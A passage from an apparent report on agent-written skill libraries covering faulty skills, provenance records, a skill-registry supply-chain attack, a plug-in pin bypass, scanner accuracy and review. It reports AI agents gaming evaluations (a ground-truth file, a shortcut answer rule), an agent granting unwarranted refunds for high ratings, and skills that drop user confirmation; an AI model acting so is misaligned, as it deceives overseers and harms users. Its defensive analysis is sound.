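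The experiment also suggests that a slightly worse skill can win a comparison by luck. Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max doing the tasks, writing the skills and judging them. Scores rose in all four categories they report. Success on search tasks went from 30.00 to 34.55 per cent on day 4, and on safety tasks from 24 to 32 per cent on day 5. But the logs for the nights before those two rises list no new or revised skills in the category that improved, only a higher score when the existing skills were retested.

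A skill can earn a high score by a method that won't work on later tasks. In one SkillClaw example, a revised skill told the agent to look for other useful files when an expected one was missing. The agent found several, including one called `gt_boxes.json`. The task was to detect objects in images, and in machine learning "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", the correct answers. Ma and colleagues don't say what the file contained, and they present the case as an improvement in robustness.

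*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* describes an automatically developed skill that raised a model's average accuracy but made it worse on many questions. In a set of 124 mathematics questions, one answer option came up repeatedly and was correct whenever it appeared, and the skill included a rule for picking it. With the skill, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2 to 71.5 per cent on the 53 questions with that option and fell from 52.7 to 43.7 per cent on the other 71. Overall accuracy rose from about 35 to 56 per cent, so an admission check based on the average would have accepted the skill, even though it made the model worse at the questions that required mathematics.

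Agents may also rely more on a procedure the more often they have used it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that they could rarely solve without experience from an earlier task, then changed the conditions so that the experience was out of date. Agents succeeded in 46 per cent of the changed tasks with one earlier task in the conversation, 33 per cent with three, and 26 per cent with ten. When the experience was still valid, they succeeded in at least 97 per cent, however much of it they had. These results are for experience held in a conversation rather than in a library, but in a separate comparison, scripts that agents had written and stored also lost much of their benefit when they were out of date.

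Shao and colleagues give an example of how one apparent success can change an agent's later behaviour, though it is only an analogy because it involves memory rather than skills. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, storing past interactions and customers' ratings, and tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour remained stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

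The logs make this explanation plausible, though Shao and colleagues don't report rerunning the simulation without that one refund. They compared agents with and without memory in 40 constructed cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the stored experiences, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8 per cent. Adding a prompt instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate only to 51.4 per cent.

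A skill could gain trust in the same way. If a customer-service agent saved "offer a refund early" as a skill after that high rating, each satisfied customer would count as another success, even though the company was paying for the refunds.

### Stored skills and fresh code over 40 uses

None of the experiments described here adds a single accidental fault to an otherwise sound library and tracks its effects over a long series of ordinary tasks. Shao and colleagues stop after the second task, and the longer studies change many entries at once. An invented example can still show what those effects would depend on.

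Suppose an agent needs to extract an archive 40 times and has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious mistake whenever it writes the code. If it writes fresh code each time, the expected number of faulty uses is 40 × 0.05 = 2, scattered among the 40, and there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one.

If the agent writes the code once and stores it, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 40 uses are sound and a 5 per cent chance that all 40 are faulty. The expected number of faulty uses is again 2, but the faults now occur rarely and all together instead of often and a few at a time.

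Repair is what makes the stored version better. Let p be the chance that the stored skill is faulty, n the number of uses, and q the chance that someone notices the fault on any one faulty use. If a successful repair follows at once, the expected number of faulty uses is

p × (1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>) / q

With p = 0.05, n = 40 and q = 0.1, this gives about 0.49, a quarter of the figure for fresh code. A faulty skill would then be used about ten times on average before someone fixed it. Fixing a mistake in fresh code corrects only one result, because the next task starts with new code.

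| Situation | Expected faulty uses out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Fresh code every time | 2.00 |
| Stored skill, never repaired | 2.00 |
| Stored skill, 10% chance of noticing each faulty use | 0.49 |
| Same, but the fault is in four copies, each used ten times and repaired separately | 1.30 |
| Stored skill, 1% chance of noticing | 1.66 |
| Stored skill, 0.1% chance of noticing | 1.96 |

The advantage disappears when nobody notices the fault, and the extraction tool's fault is hard to notice because it does visible damage only when an archive contains a dangerous path. If one archive in 100 has such a path and a person notices the damage one time in ten, the chance of noticing the fault on any given use is 0.1 per cent, and the stored tool is hardly better than fresh code. The fault in the converter that splits "Smith, John" into two columns is much easier to catch because it appears in a file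 the user opens.

Copies also reduce the advantage. In the table's example, somebody has to discover the same fault four times, because repairing one copy doesn't fix the other three. With 40 copies used once each, the expected number would be back to 2.

Sharing a tool can also mean that a fault affects more uses before it is repaired. If eight users each run the tool five times in one day and repairs arrive only overnight, all 40 uses take place before the first repair, even if someone notices the fault early that day. Over a longer period, a shared library would still benefit from having eight people who might notice faults.

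The calculation also assumes that the stored skill is as likely to be faulty as fresh code. It could be less likely if the library has a good admission check, or more likely if the agent writes the skill for one case and then uses it for others. If each faulty use has a 10 per cent chance of being noticed, the stored skill is the better choice as long as its chance of being faulty is below about 20 per cent. Without any repair, the limit is 5 per cent, which is fresh code's own chance of being faulty.

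Fresh code may be less varied than this comparison assumes. If a model omits the path check because it doesn't associate archives with that danger, it will probably omit it from most of the 40 programs. The faults would then be as concentrated as in a library, but there would be no single file to repair. To prevent more of them, a user would have to tell the agent to check the paths every time, and a skill would be the natural place to save that instruction.

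If an attacker's archive exploits a fault in a shared extraction tool, it will work against every agent that uses the tool. If each agent wrote its own extraction code and only 5 per cent of the programs had the fault, the same archive would fail against most of them. For a skill that handles files from strangers, a 5 per cent chance of failing everywhere may be worse than failing in 5 per cent of cases, even though the expected number of faulty uses is the same.

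## Recording where a skill came from

A provenance record shows who or what wrote a skill, what material it came from, and what has happened to it since. Someone who finds a fault in a skill can often correct the file in a few minutes, but it takes longer to find the other skills that contain the same mistake and the finished tasks that relied on it. The file gives little help with that search, so the information has to come from the provenance record.

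### What the record contains

A useful record for an agent-written skill would cover all of the following, none of which the Agent Skills format requires.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model and harness version | Which other skills did the same setup write, and could they share its mistakes? |
| Task and trajectory | What was the agent trying to do, and on what input did the procedure work? |
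| Outside material read | Did the method come from a manual, web page or downloaded skill that later proved wrong or malicious? |
| Parent skills | Which stored skills did the agent call, copy or have in its context? |
| Edits | What changed in each version, when and why? |
| Tests | Which version passed which checks, and on what inputs? |
| Approver | Did a person, a model or nobody accept this version? |
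| Later uses | Which tasks ran which version, and what did they produce? |

The harness can log most of a skill's origins as the model creates the skill, because the harness supplies the model's context and carries out its actions. If the model writes the record afterwards, it may leave out a page it read or give a plausible but wrong reason for an edit.

The list of parent skills should include every skill in the agent's context, since the agent may have imitated any of them. For Voyager, that would mean up to five parents for each new program, most of them perhaps irrelevant. Some skills would then be tested unnecessarily, but a faulty copy can stay in use if its parent isn't listed.

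Tests and approvals apply only to the version of a skill that was tested or approved. If an agent edits a skill after a user approves it, the approval doesn't cover the new version.

The list of later uses is the most sensitive part of a skill's record, because the inputs may be private documents. A harness can store each file's location and a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) instead of a copy. The drawback is that the user can then check an old result only if the original file still exists.

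### Logging changes to the library

Li names ten operations that can change a skill library. Five of them cover most routine upkeep:

- Add puts a new skill into the library.
- Refine edits a skill's content but keeps its interface, so other skills can call it as before.
- Merge combines several skills.
- Split divides one skill into components.
- Prune removes a skill or puts it in quarantine.

The others are distil, which condenses trajectories into a skill; abstract, which turns a specific procedure into a template; compose, which chains skills together; rewrite, which changes a skill's body and possibly its interface; and rerank, which reorders skills for retrieval without altering them.

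Li introduced these names to compare research systems, few of which support all ten operations, but they would also work as entries in a log. In Li's notation, a change to the library L is

L<sub>t+1</sub> = Apply(u<sub>t</sub>(τ<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>), L<sub>t</sub>)

Here τ is the trigger, such as a failed task or a scheduled review, and r is the evidence used to choose a change, such as a test result or a complaint. Together they determine u, a list of operations, each with an instruction. If the harness stores all of this along with the old and new files, a person can restore any earlier state of the library and see why it changed. For the two overlapping spreadsheet converters, an entry might look like this:

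```
operation:    merge
instruction:  combine the duplicate spreadsheet exporters
trigger:      weekly review
evidence:     both descriptions match the same requests
inputs:       sheet-to-csv v3, export-sheet-data v1
result:       sheet-to-csv v4
check:        passed on 6 test sheets
approved by:  nobody
```

Programmers already keep file histories with version control software such as Git. Li points out that these histories record who edited a file and when, but not which trajectory, check or evidence from use justified accepting the change.

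Merging also makes it hard to tell who wrote a skill. Suppose a person wrote the part of sheet-to-csv that puts quotation marks around cells, and an agent wrote all of export-sheet-data. The model that merges them is likely to write new code instead of pasting the two files together, so a line in the result may come from either parent or neither. The merged skill may even have a fault that neither parent had, for example if one counted columns from zero and the other from one. Git would attribute every new or changed line to whoever saved the merged file. The log can't show who wrote each line either, but it records both parents and the model that combined them.

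A rewrite can hide a skill's origin. The new version may not share a single line with the old one, so a text comparison won't connect them, even if the model kept the same method and the same wrong assumption. Searching for the old name or parameters won't help if those changed too. The only reliable way to connect the two versions is a link that the harness logged during the rewrite.

### Recalling a faulty parser

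An invented example shows how the record works in a recall. In July, a user notices that a German invoice for 1,250 euros appears in a spreadsheet as 1.25. The agent had used parse-amount, a skill it wrote to turn printed amounts into numbers. The invoice shows "1.250,00" because German uses the comma as the decimal mark, but the skill deletes commas and treats the point as the decimal mark, which gives 1.25000, or 1.25.

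The record lists three versions:

1. Version 1, from 3 March, only removes currency signs.
2. Version 2, from 10 March, also deletes commas. The agent made this change after version 1 stopped with an error on the American amount "1,250.00". The new version passed a test on 12 invoices.
3. Version 3, from 2 May, adds support for negative amounts in brackets.

The user has the agent run the German amount through each version. Version 1 stops with an error, while versions 2 and 3 return 1.25, so the wrong results began on 10 March. The user can also see from the test record that the check missed the fault because all 12 invoices were American.

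The agent then follows the links from versions 2 and 3 to other skills and tests each of those on the German amount. Format-address was written with version 2 in context but doesn't handle amounts, so it is unaffected. Monthly-expenses calls parse-amount, so repairing parse-amount will fix it too. Read-receipts has its own copy of the line that deletes commas, and import-ledger comes from a merge that included version 3, so each needs a separate repair.

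Finally, the record of later uses shows which tasks ran any of these skills while they had the fault. The table counts each task once.

| Skill | Tasks with the fault present | Tasks with a decimal comma in the input |
|---|---|---|
| parse-amount, used directly | 64 | 8 |
| monthly-expenses | 22 | 3 |
| read-receipts | 31 | 5 |
| import-ledger | 14 | 1 |
| Total | 131 | 17 |

Searching the stored inputs for decimal commas narrows the 131 tasks to 17, which the agent can rerun with the repaired skills. If a later task used one of the 17 outputs, as a tax estimate might use a monthly total, the user has to check that task too.

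With only the final version of parse-amount, the user could still reproduce the fault and fix it. A search for the line that deletes commas might find read-receipts, but would miss import-ledger if the merge had reworded the code. The user wouldn't know when the fault began or which tasks had run the skill, so they would have to check everything the agent had produced from an invoice or receipt. A Git history would supply the versions and their dates, but not the tasks that ran them. If the harness had kept its old conversations, searching them for the skill's name might recover some of the uses.

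Some of the missing information would be unrecoverable, including which invoices the agent had tested and whether anyone had approved the change. Asking the model in a new session why it deleted the commas wouldn't help, because it would have no access to the old session's context and could only guess.

### Edit histories on GitHub

Public skills give some idea of what ordinary file histories preserve. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied skill files on the code-sharing site GitHub between September 2025 and April 2026. From 296,051 candidate files, they kept 84,200 that had more than three commits, or saved changes. These files had 750,898 commits in total.

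The study left out files with few commits, but even so, 58.5 per cent of the skills had fewer than five edits after their creation, and only 4 per cent had more than 20. A typical public skill probably gets less upkeep than that. Edits tended to come in bursts, and 83.1 per cent of the gaps between consecutive edits were a week or less. A task's date is therefore a poor guide to which version of a skill it used, and the harness needs to log the version itself.

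The histories also don't record the reason for a change in any fixed form. For a subset of 5,628 frequently edited skills, Huang, Cao and colleagues had a language model infer the reason from the commit message, the changed lines and the rest of the skill. The model classified about half of the changes as improvements to a skill that already worked. Its labels matched the researchers' manual labels for 84 per cent of a sample, so roughly one label in six could be wrong.

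Even when the reason for an edit is correctly identified, the edit may not have achieved its purpose. The researchers manually confirmed 876 commits meant to improve security and ran two security scanners on the skills before and after each one. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2 per cent of the commits, more after 12.5 per cent, and the same number after the rest. Snyk's reported fewer after 10.8 per cent and more after 7.3 per cent. Scanners miss things, so some of the commits with no measured effect may have improved security. Still, a note of "improved security" in an edit log is weak evidence of improvement unless a test result accompanies it.

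The study calls everyone who edited a skill a developer and doesn't separate agents from people. The committer's software supplies the name on a Git commit, so an agent working on a user's computer can commit under the user's name. The commit message may credit the agent as a co-author, but Git doesn't require it to. GitHub histories therefore can't show whether agent-written skills need more repairs than human-written ones.

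### SkillWiki

*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that stores source material, such as trajectories, documents and scripts, separately from the skills that agents make from it. A provenance graph links each skill to its sources, earlier versions, checks, uses and the other skills it depends on. A user can trace a skill back to a document or look up the record of its executions.

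Each skill also has one of eight states: raw experience, candidate, draft, verified, released, degraded, deprecated or archived. When an agent proposes a change, SkillWiki saves a snapshot of the skill and compares the old and new versions, including their interfaces, dependencies and tests. It then reviews the change before release. Agents do all of this by default, but users can step in at any point and override the agents' decisions. A skill that passed review will therefore often have been reviewed by a model, so its record should state whether a person or a model approved it.

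Huang, Ding and colleagues tested whether SkillWiki could turn 125 pieces of material into skills, 25 from each of five types of source. It produced candidate skills from 99 of them, including 24 of the 25 trajectories but only 17 of the 25 documents. All 99 candidates became governed skills in the library. Either every candidate was good enough or the checks were too lenient, and the published results don't show which.

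Huang, Ding and colleagues tested the full lifecycle in a case study of one skill, which was based on a document about a programming interface. The skill passed through all eight states, including a repair and eventual archiving, so the software can carry a skill through the whole process. The case study doesn't establish how often the repairs are correct or whether the graph would find every affected task in a recall. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the system with tens of thousands of skills, measured its effect on agents' performance in a range of tasks, or established whether a library that keeps changing itself stays stable over a long period.

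### Hashes, signatures and version pins

A provenance record is useful only if it describes the skill that the agent loads. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, and with a modern hash function it is practically impossible to make two different files with the same hash. If a skill file's hash matches the one in its record, this shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded.

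A digital signature identifies a file's publisher. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed those exact contents. A version pin restricts the installer to one version, identified by a version number or, more strictly, by a hash.

Signing and pinning a skill don't establish that it works correctly. If the user signed and pinned version 3 of parse-amount, which turns 1,250 euros into 1.25, every copy would be authentic and have the same bug. The pin would also keep out the repaired version until somebody changed the pin. If the harness automatically signed a skill that an agent wrote, the signature would show which installation the skill came from, but not that a person had read it.

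A trusted skill can change after someone has checked it unless it is pinned to a fixed version. Red Hat (2026) warns that a user who reinstalls an unpinned plug-in for Claude Code gets whatever is then in its main branch. The skill may also run a command that starts a script, which contacts an outside server. The user agreed only to the installation, and a hash of SKILL.md covers none of these later steps.

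An attacker exploited this kind of trust in July 2026 on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip and published them under a similar organisation name. The copies first appeared in the registry on 5 July and were harmless at first. On 11 July, the attacker added the same malicious setup guide to seven folders, with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected access keys and other credentials.

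The skills had more than 1.7 million installations by 2 August. That total covers several skills and can count one person many times, so the number of victims is unknown. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. By contrast, researchers had spotted two malicious Python packages by the same attacker within two hours of publication. Removing the skills from the registry didn't delete installed copies, so users had to do that themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

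Pinning the files to their 5 July versions would have kept the malicious guide out. A signature wouldn't have, because it would have confirmed only the publisher, and the same publisher released both the harmless version and the malicious update. A hash of the guide wouldn't have detected a change to the program it told agents to download, because the attacker could replace that program without changing the guide.

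Hashes are more useful for the clean-up, since all seven guides were identical and one hash finds every exact copy. But if an agent had read the guide in July and then written its own skill for installing Paperclip, that skill could contain the same download command in a file with a different hash. A record of the outside material the agent had read would make that skill easy to find.

Pins can also fail because of how the software applies them. *Plugin4Shell*, a disclosure by the security company AIR, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that lets a malicious plug-in silently replace a trusted one despite a pin. AIR sells a firewall for AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*), so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

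Git identifies each commit by a hash, usually written as 40 characters, and a plug-in marketplace can pin the commit it has reviewed. A Git branch has a name and can point to different commits over time. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that an attacker who controls a plug-in's repository can name a branch after the pinned hash and make it the default. When Claude Code, Codex or Copilot tries to fetch the pinned commit, Git may supply the branch instead. Gemini CLI has a different version of the flaw. None of the four compared the commit it received with the pin.

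The attack requires no action from the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR as saying that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer version, the agent fetches the plug-in again and can receive the attacker's code.

The attack also depends on where the plug-in's code is hosted. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. GitHub cited this protection in its response, and AIR replied that Copilot can use repositories on other sites.

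AIR built working exploits for all four agents, but that is not evidence that attackers have used the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes after AIR reported it, which supports AIR's claim better than the disclosure alone. By mid-September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI without patching it.

The same mistake could make a provenance record wrong. If a harness copies the pinned hash into its log without checking the files, the log will list the reviewed version for tasks that ran the attacker's code. To avoid this, the harness has to compute the hash from the loaded files each time it loads a skill.

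## What people and scanners can find by reading a skill

A matching hash shows that a skill file is the one in the record. A person or program has to read or run the file to find out whether it contains a mistake. Being able to read skills is one of the main arguments for keeping procedures in a library instead of training them into a model.

### The argument for readable libraries

If a stored skill makes an agent misread German amounts, a user can open the file and find the line that deletes commas. The user can also compare the file with last month's version, search the library for the same line elsewhere, and correct or delete the skill. If the same mistake came from the model's weights, nobody could reliably identify the weights responsible. Destefanis argues that because skills are ordinary files, most of the methods programmers use to maintain code apply to them.

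Badhe and colleagues rate skills as only partly verifiable before use, even though people and scanners can read them. They rate tools with a fixed interface as verifiable, because software can compare each call with a formal list of permitted inputs.

Reviewing a skill is difficult partly because a model has to interpret the instructions. A reviewer who reads "archive old invoices" has to guess which invoices the model will count as old. The meaning of a line can also depend on the surrounding text. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied lines in public skills that affect how much control people keep over an agent. For example, "push without confirmation" lets the agent publish code without asking when it appears in a list of steps, but forbids this when it appears under the heading "Never". A text search finds the line in both places. When Sanko and Tian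 tried keyword search on 400 labelled lines, only a fifth of the lines it picked out loosened control.

Other faults appear only when skills are used together. For example, one skill might move old invoices out of a folder, and another might add up the invoices in that folder to report the year's spending. Both work as intended, but if the first runs before the second, the reported total is too low. A reviewer can't read every combination. A library of 200 skills has 19,900 pairs, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 415 eight-hour days.

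A reader also can't tell from a skill's text alone when the agent will use it, because that depends on the model, the user's wording and the descriptions of all the other skills. Even if the reader finds a tool sound, the agent may use it unsafely, as in the tests described earlier. In Claude Code, a skill's author can partly prevent unwanted use by turning off automatic selection, so that the skill runs only when the user calls it by name.

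The harness determines what an agent can do while following a skill. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the same SKILL.md can run in isolation through Anthropic's API but with all of the user's permissions in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. A skill doesn't have to state what access it needs, so a reviewer can't tell from the file whether a given level of isolation is right for it.

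### Reviewing one skill line by line

A careful reader can still find a lot. In this invented example, an agent has helped a user clear out a folder of invoices and saved the procedure as a skill:

```
name: archive-invoices
description: Archives invoices. Use for any task with invoices.

1. Open the page "Retention rules" on the team wiki and follow it.
2. Run: python scripts/archive.py ~/Invoices
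   This copies invoices older than 90 days to the archive server.
3. If the server asks for a password, enter Inv-Archive-2291.
4. Do not ask the user to confirm.
```

The script has five lines:

```
import pathlib, subprocess, sys, time
for f in pathlib.Path(sys.argv[1]).iterdir():
    if time.time() - f.stat().st_mtime > 30 * 86400:
        subprocess.run(["scp", f, "archive:/invoices/"])
        f.unlink()
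```

The skill finds files in the folder that nobody has changed for 30 days, copies each one to the archive server with the scp program, and then deletes the original.

A reviewer can't tell from the stated purpose "Archives invoices" whether the originals should stay in the folder. The reviewer needs to know this before judging the script, and may have to ask the user or look at the trajectory of the first task.

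**Conditions of use.** The condition "any task with invoices" is far too broad for a skill that archives old invoices. An agent looking for a supplier's phone number on an invoice could select the skill and start moving files. A better condition would be "use only when the user asks to archive old invoices".

If a skill links to an external wiki page for its rules, a reviewer can read the page today, but the agent will follow whatever is on the page when it runs the skill. The reviewer could copy the rules into the skill, but someone would then have to keep the copy up to date.

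A reviewer checks what each command in a skill reads, changes and sends. If a skill reads a folder, sends files to a server and deletes them, the deletion deserves the most attention because it may be impossible to undo.

**Mismatch between instructions and script.** According to the instructions, the script copies invoices older than 90 days, but it actually moves invoices older than 30 days. The reviewer can't tell from the files which behavior the user wanted.

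**Secrets.** A password in a skill is visible to anyone who can open the folder, and it enters the model's context whenever the agent reads the skill. Red Hat advises against putting credentials in a skill and recommends scanning for them with a tool such as TruffleHog. If the library keeps old versions, the password will still be in them after the line is removed, so the user should also change the password.

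**Missing confirmation.** Sanko and Tian estimate that about one in 17 English-language public skills contains an instruction that loosens human control, and 70 per cent of the instructions they labelled applied unconditionally. Most are meant to let a job run without interruption. In this skill, though, the instruction removes the user's chance to notice that files are about to disappear.

**Assumptions.** The script treats every file in the folder as an invoice and uses the date of its last change to work out the invoice's age. It also doesn't check that copying worked. Python's `subprocess.run` doesn't stop the script when the command it starts fails, so if the server is down, the script deletes invoices that it never copied. scp overwrites files with the same name, so if a user saves a new `invoice.pdf` every month, each one replaces the previous one in the archive.

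The agent that wrote this skill probably ran it once, with the server working and no repeated names, and saw the old invoices arrive in the archive.

### Reading, scanning and running

The table compares four ways of looking for these faults. The entries are judgements about this one skill, not measured rates.

| Fault | Person reading | Static analysis | Model as judge | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
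| Use condition too broad | Likely to notice | No | Likely to notice | Only if the test includes other invoice tasks |
| Password in the text | Likely to notice | Yes, if it fits a known pattern | Likely to notice | No |
| Deletes instead of copying | Only by reading the script | Finds the deletion, not the contradiction | Likely to notice | Yes |
| 30 days instead of 90 | Only by comparing both files | No | Likely to notice | Only with a file between those ages |
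| Deletes after a failed copy | Needs knowledge of Python | Yes, with a suitable rule | May notice | Only if the copy fails |
| Overwrites files of the same name | Easy to miss | No | May notice | Only with repeated names |
| Spoils another skill's totals | Only by knowing both skills | No | Only if it sees both skills | Only if both skills run |

Static analysis means examining a skill with fixed rules, without running it. It is fast and gives the same result each time, but it works best on code. *SkillsMetric* (Chen and Ji, 2026) reports that its static analyser detected 93 per cent of skills that secretly send out data, but only 42 per cent of those that manipulate the agent through ordinary language. Static analysis also can't show whether a deletion is a mistake, because many good skills delete files.

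A model can compare the instructions with the script, and so could find the two mismatches here. But it may also miss the same problem as the model that wrote the skill, as with the model-written tests discussed earlier.

Running the skill in a test environment shows what happens, including how the agent interprets the instructions. *AgentTrap* (2026) argues for this because the best outside scanner tested flagged only 50 of 91 malicious tasks. However, a test run reveals only the behaviour that its inputs trigger. Red Hat recommends running skill scripts in isolation with restricted outgoing connections. In this case the restriction would happen to be a good test, because the copy would fail and the tester would find the invoices gone.

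### How often scanners are right

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison, testing six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, some from public registries and others built by researchers. The study ran the scanners that use a language model with three different models, and the table gives the result with the model that best balanced misses and false alarms.

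| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged (%) | Benign skills flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1 | 12.0 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and model | 95.1 | 17.8 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules | 52.0 | 17.3 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and model | 94.2 | 22.2 |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1 | 50.4 |
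| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.1 | 8.5 |
| skill-vetter | Model | 93.0 | 6.3 |

Adding a model greatly improved detection. Skill-vetter, itself a skill whose instructions guide a coding agent through a review, had the best balance overall. It still missed 62 malicious skills, so passing a scan doesn't establish that a skill is safe.

When few skills are malicious, even a fairly low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If 10 skills in a library of 1,000 were malicious, a scanner with skill-vetter's rates would flag about nine of them along with 62 benign ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct. *SkillGate* (2026) reports much higher false-alarm rates for two existing scanners, which wrongly flagged 17.4 and 50.4 per cent of 1,500 benign files.

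Yang and colleagues traced 36 per cent of the findings behind false alarms to skills using credentials or local files, usually as part of their normal function. One phone-call skill set off a false alarm by sending its access key to the service that issued it. The researchers revised skill-vetter's instructions to address such errors and tested it with GPT-5.4 on a new set of 150 benign and 150 malicious skills. False alarms fell from about 66 to 9, and it missed about 6 malicious skills instead of 11.

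Model-based scanners can also give different verdicts on the same file. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times on 129 skills from public registries. AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3 per cent of the skills, SkillSpector on 57.4 per cent and skill-vetter on 33.3 per cent. The overall scores varied much less, because errors that disappeared on some skills appeared on others. Someone who scans a skill only once wouldn't see that the verdict can change. The choice of model matters too. In *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), one scanner caught between 81.2 and 98.3 per cent of malicious skills, depending on which of five models it used.

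None of these figures applies to archive-invoices. Yang and colleagues sorted skills by intent and harm, and excluded skills that had a legitimate purpose but behaved harmfully. That group would include skills an agent had written with accidental faults. There appears to be no published detection rate for accidental faults in agent-written skills.

Sanko and Tian's study comes closest, because it looked for instructions that are risky but mostly not malicious. Its test set contained 61 such instructions among 400 lines. SkillSpector, using GPT-5.4, caught 46 per cent of them, and only 27 per cent of its flags were correct. Another 23 per cent of its flags were on instructions that *increased* human control, such as a requirement to ask first. When Sanko and Tian gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions, it caught 61 per cent of the risky instructions, and 71 per cent of its flags were correct.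 SkillSpector used the same model, so much of its weakness came from looking for attacks. A library's owner could likewise ask a model whether a script deletes anything before confirming that a copy exists.

*SkillAudit* (2026) reports a higher rate for a static scanner, which found 90.9 per cent of 186 security risks that experts had inserted into 29 skills. The scanner also reported some problems that weren't there, especially minor ones. Risks inserted on purpose may be easier to recognise than an agent's own oversights, and a security scanner isn't designed to look for errors such as a wrong number of days.

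### The ClawHub audit

The best-known count of bad skills covers a different population, the skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes a February audit in which Koi, a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on the site with the help of an OpenClaw agent. One of Koi's researchers validated every finding. The company classed 341 skills, or 11.9 per cent, as malicious.

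The audit is good evidence that installing a stranger's skill was risky at the time. The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload to ClawHub. OpenClaw's creator then added a feature that hides a skill once more than three users have reported it, so it works only if users notice the problem.

Koi's 12 per cent is the share of skills it judged malicious, not the share of agent-written skills that are faulty. A well-meant skill that deletes invoices would have counted as clean. The audit also didn't separate skills written by people from those written by agents. And 335 of the 341 malicious skills seemed to come from a single campaign, so the percentage mostly reflects how many files one group of attackers uploaded. An agent that saves its own work has no comparable reason to fill a library with copies of an attack. The agent's mistakes depend on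 its model, its tasks and its admission check.

Even among third-party skills, the share found to be malicious varies with the date and the collection examined. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of more than 10,700, which is less than 8 per cent. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent.

### Fifty skills a day

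Koi concluded that manual review can't keep up once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills. At ten minutes per skill, one person would have needed about 60 working days to read the 2,857 on ClawHub. Daily changes to a busy agent-written library can also be too much for manual review. If agents write or revise 50 skills a day, reading them at the same pace takes eight hours and 20 minutes, which leaves no time to test them or discuss them with whoever wrote the task.

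Scanning costs far less. Skill-vetter took an average of 78 seconds per skill with Qwen3.6, the cheapest of the three models, so scanning 50 skills would take about 65 minutes and cost six cents. But a scanner saves less reading when it flags more skills. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8 per cent of the ClawHub skills whose reports Yang and colleagues collected. At that rate, a reviewer who read only the flagged skills would still have 23 of the 50 to read each day, which would take almost four hours. Most of the accidental faults that a security scanner overlooks would be in the 27 skills nobody read.

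Red Hat recommends more thorough review for more important tasks, and a review of each new version. For an agent-written library, it makes sense to rank skills by the damage a fault could do:

| Kind of skill | Number per day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes, pays, publishes or handles secrets | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Runs other code | 15 | 8 | 120 |
| Instructions with no such actions | 30 | 1 | 30 |
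| All | 50 | | 275 |

In this invented example the work takes a little over four and a half hours, and the riskiest skills get more than twice the original ten minutes. The harness can do much of the sorting by searching for commands, as long as it searches scripts as well as SKILL.md. If it searched only SKILL.md, archive-invoices would look harmless, because its instructions mention only copying.

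Skills with the most worrying combinations of features may be rare enough for people to read in full. Sanko and Tian found that 0.8 per cent of English-language public skills combined an instruction that loosens control with a destructive command, administrator rights or a command that runs a download immediately. At that rate, someone who receives 50 skills a day would see about two such skills in a working week.

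Reviewers who rank skills by potential damage will read almost none of the third group, but a skill made only of instructions can still be wrong, like the customer-service rule to offer refunds early. Reviewers could roughly estimate how many faults the quick look misses by reading a few of these skills in full each week, chosen at random. The ranking should also consider how often each skill is used, since a minor mistake in a skill that runs 100 times a day can do more harm than a serious one in a skill that runs once a year.

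### Approval before storage

Review prevents the most damage if it happens before later tasks can use the skill. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser interface for this kind of early review. When the agent reaches an important step, it submits a proposal and waits. For a code change, the user sees an explanation, the affected files and the changed lines, and can open each file for context. The user can approve some parts, comment on individual lines or ask for a partial rewrite. A similar page shows proposed changes to the agent's memory before the system saves them.

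Zhuang and colleagues don't apply this to skill libraries, but a new skill is also a change to text and code. Approving it in parts would help with archive-invoices, where the user might accept the copying but reject the deletion.

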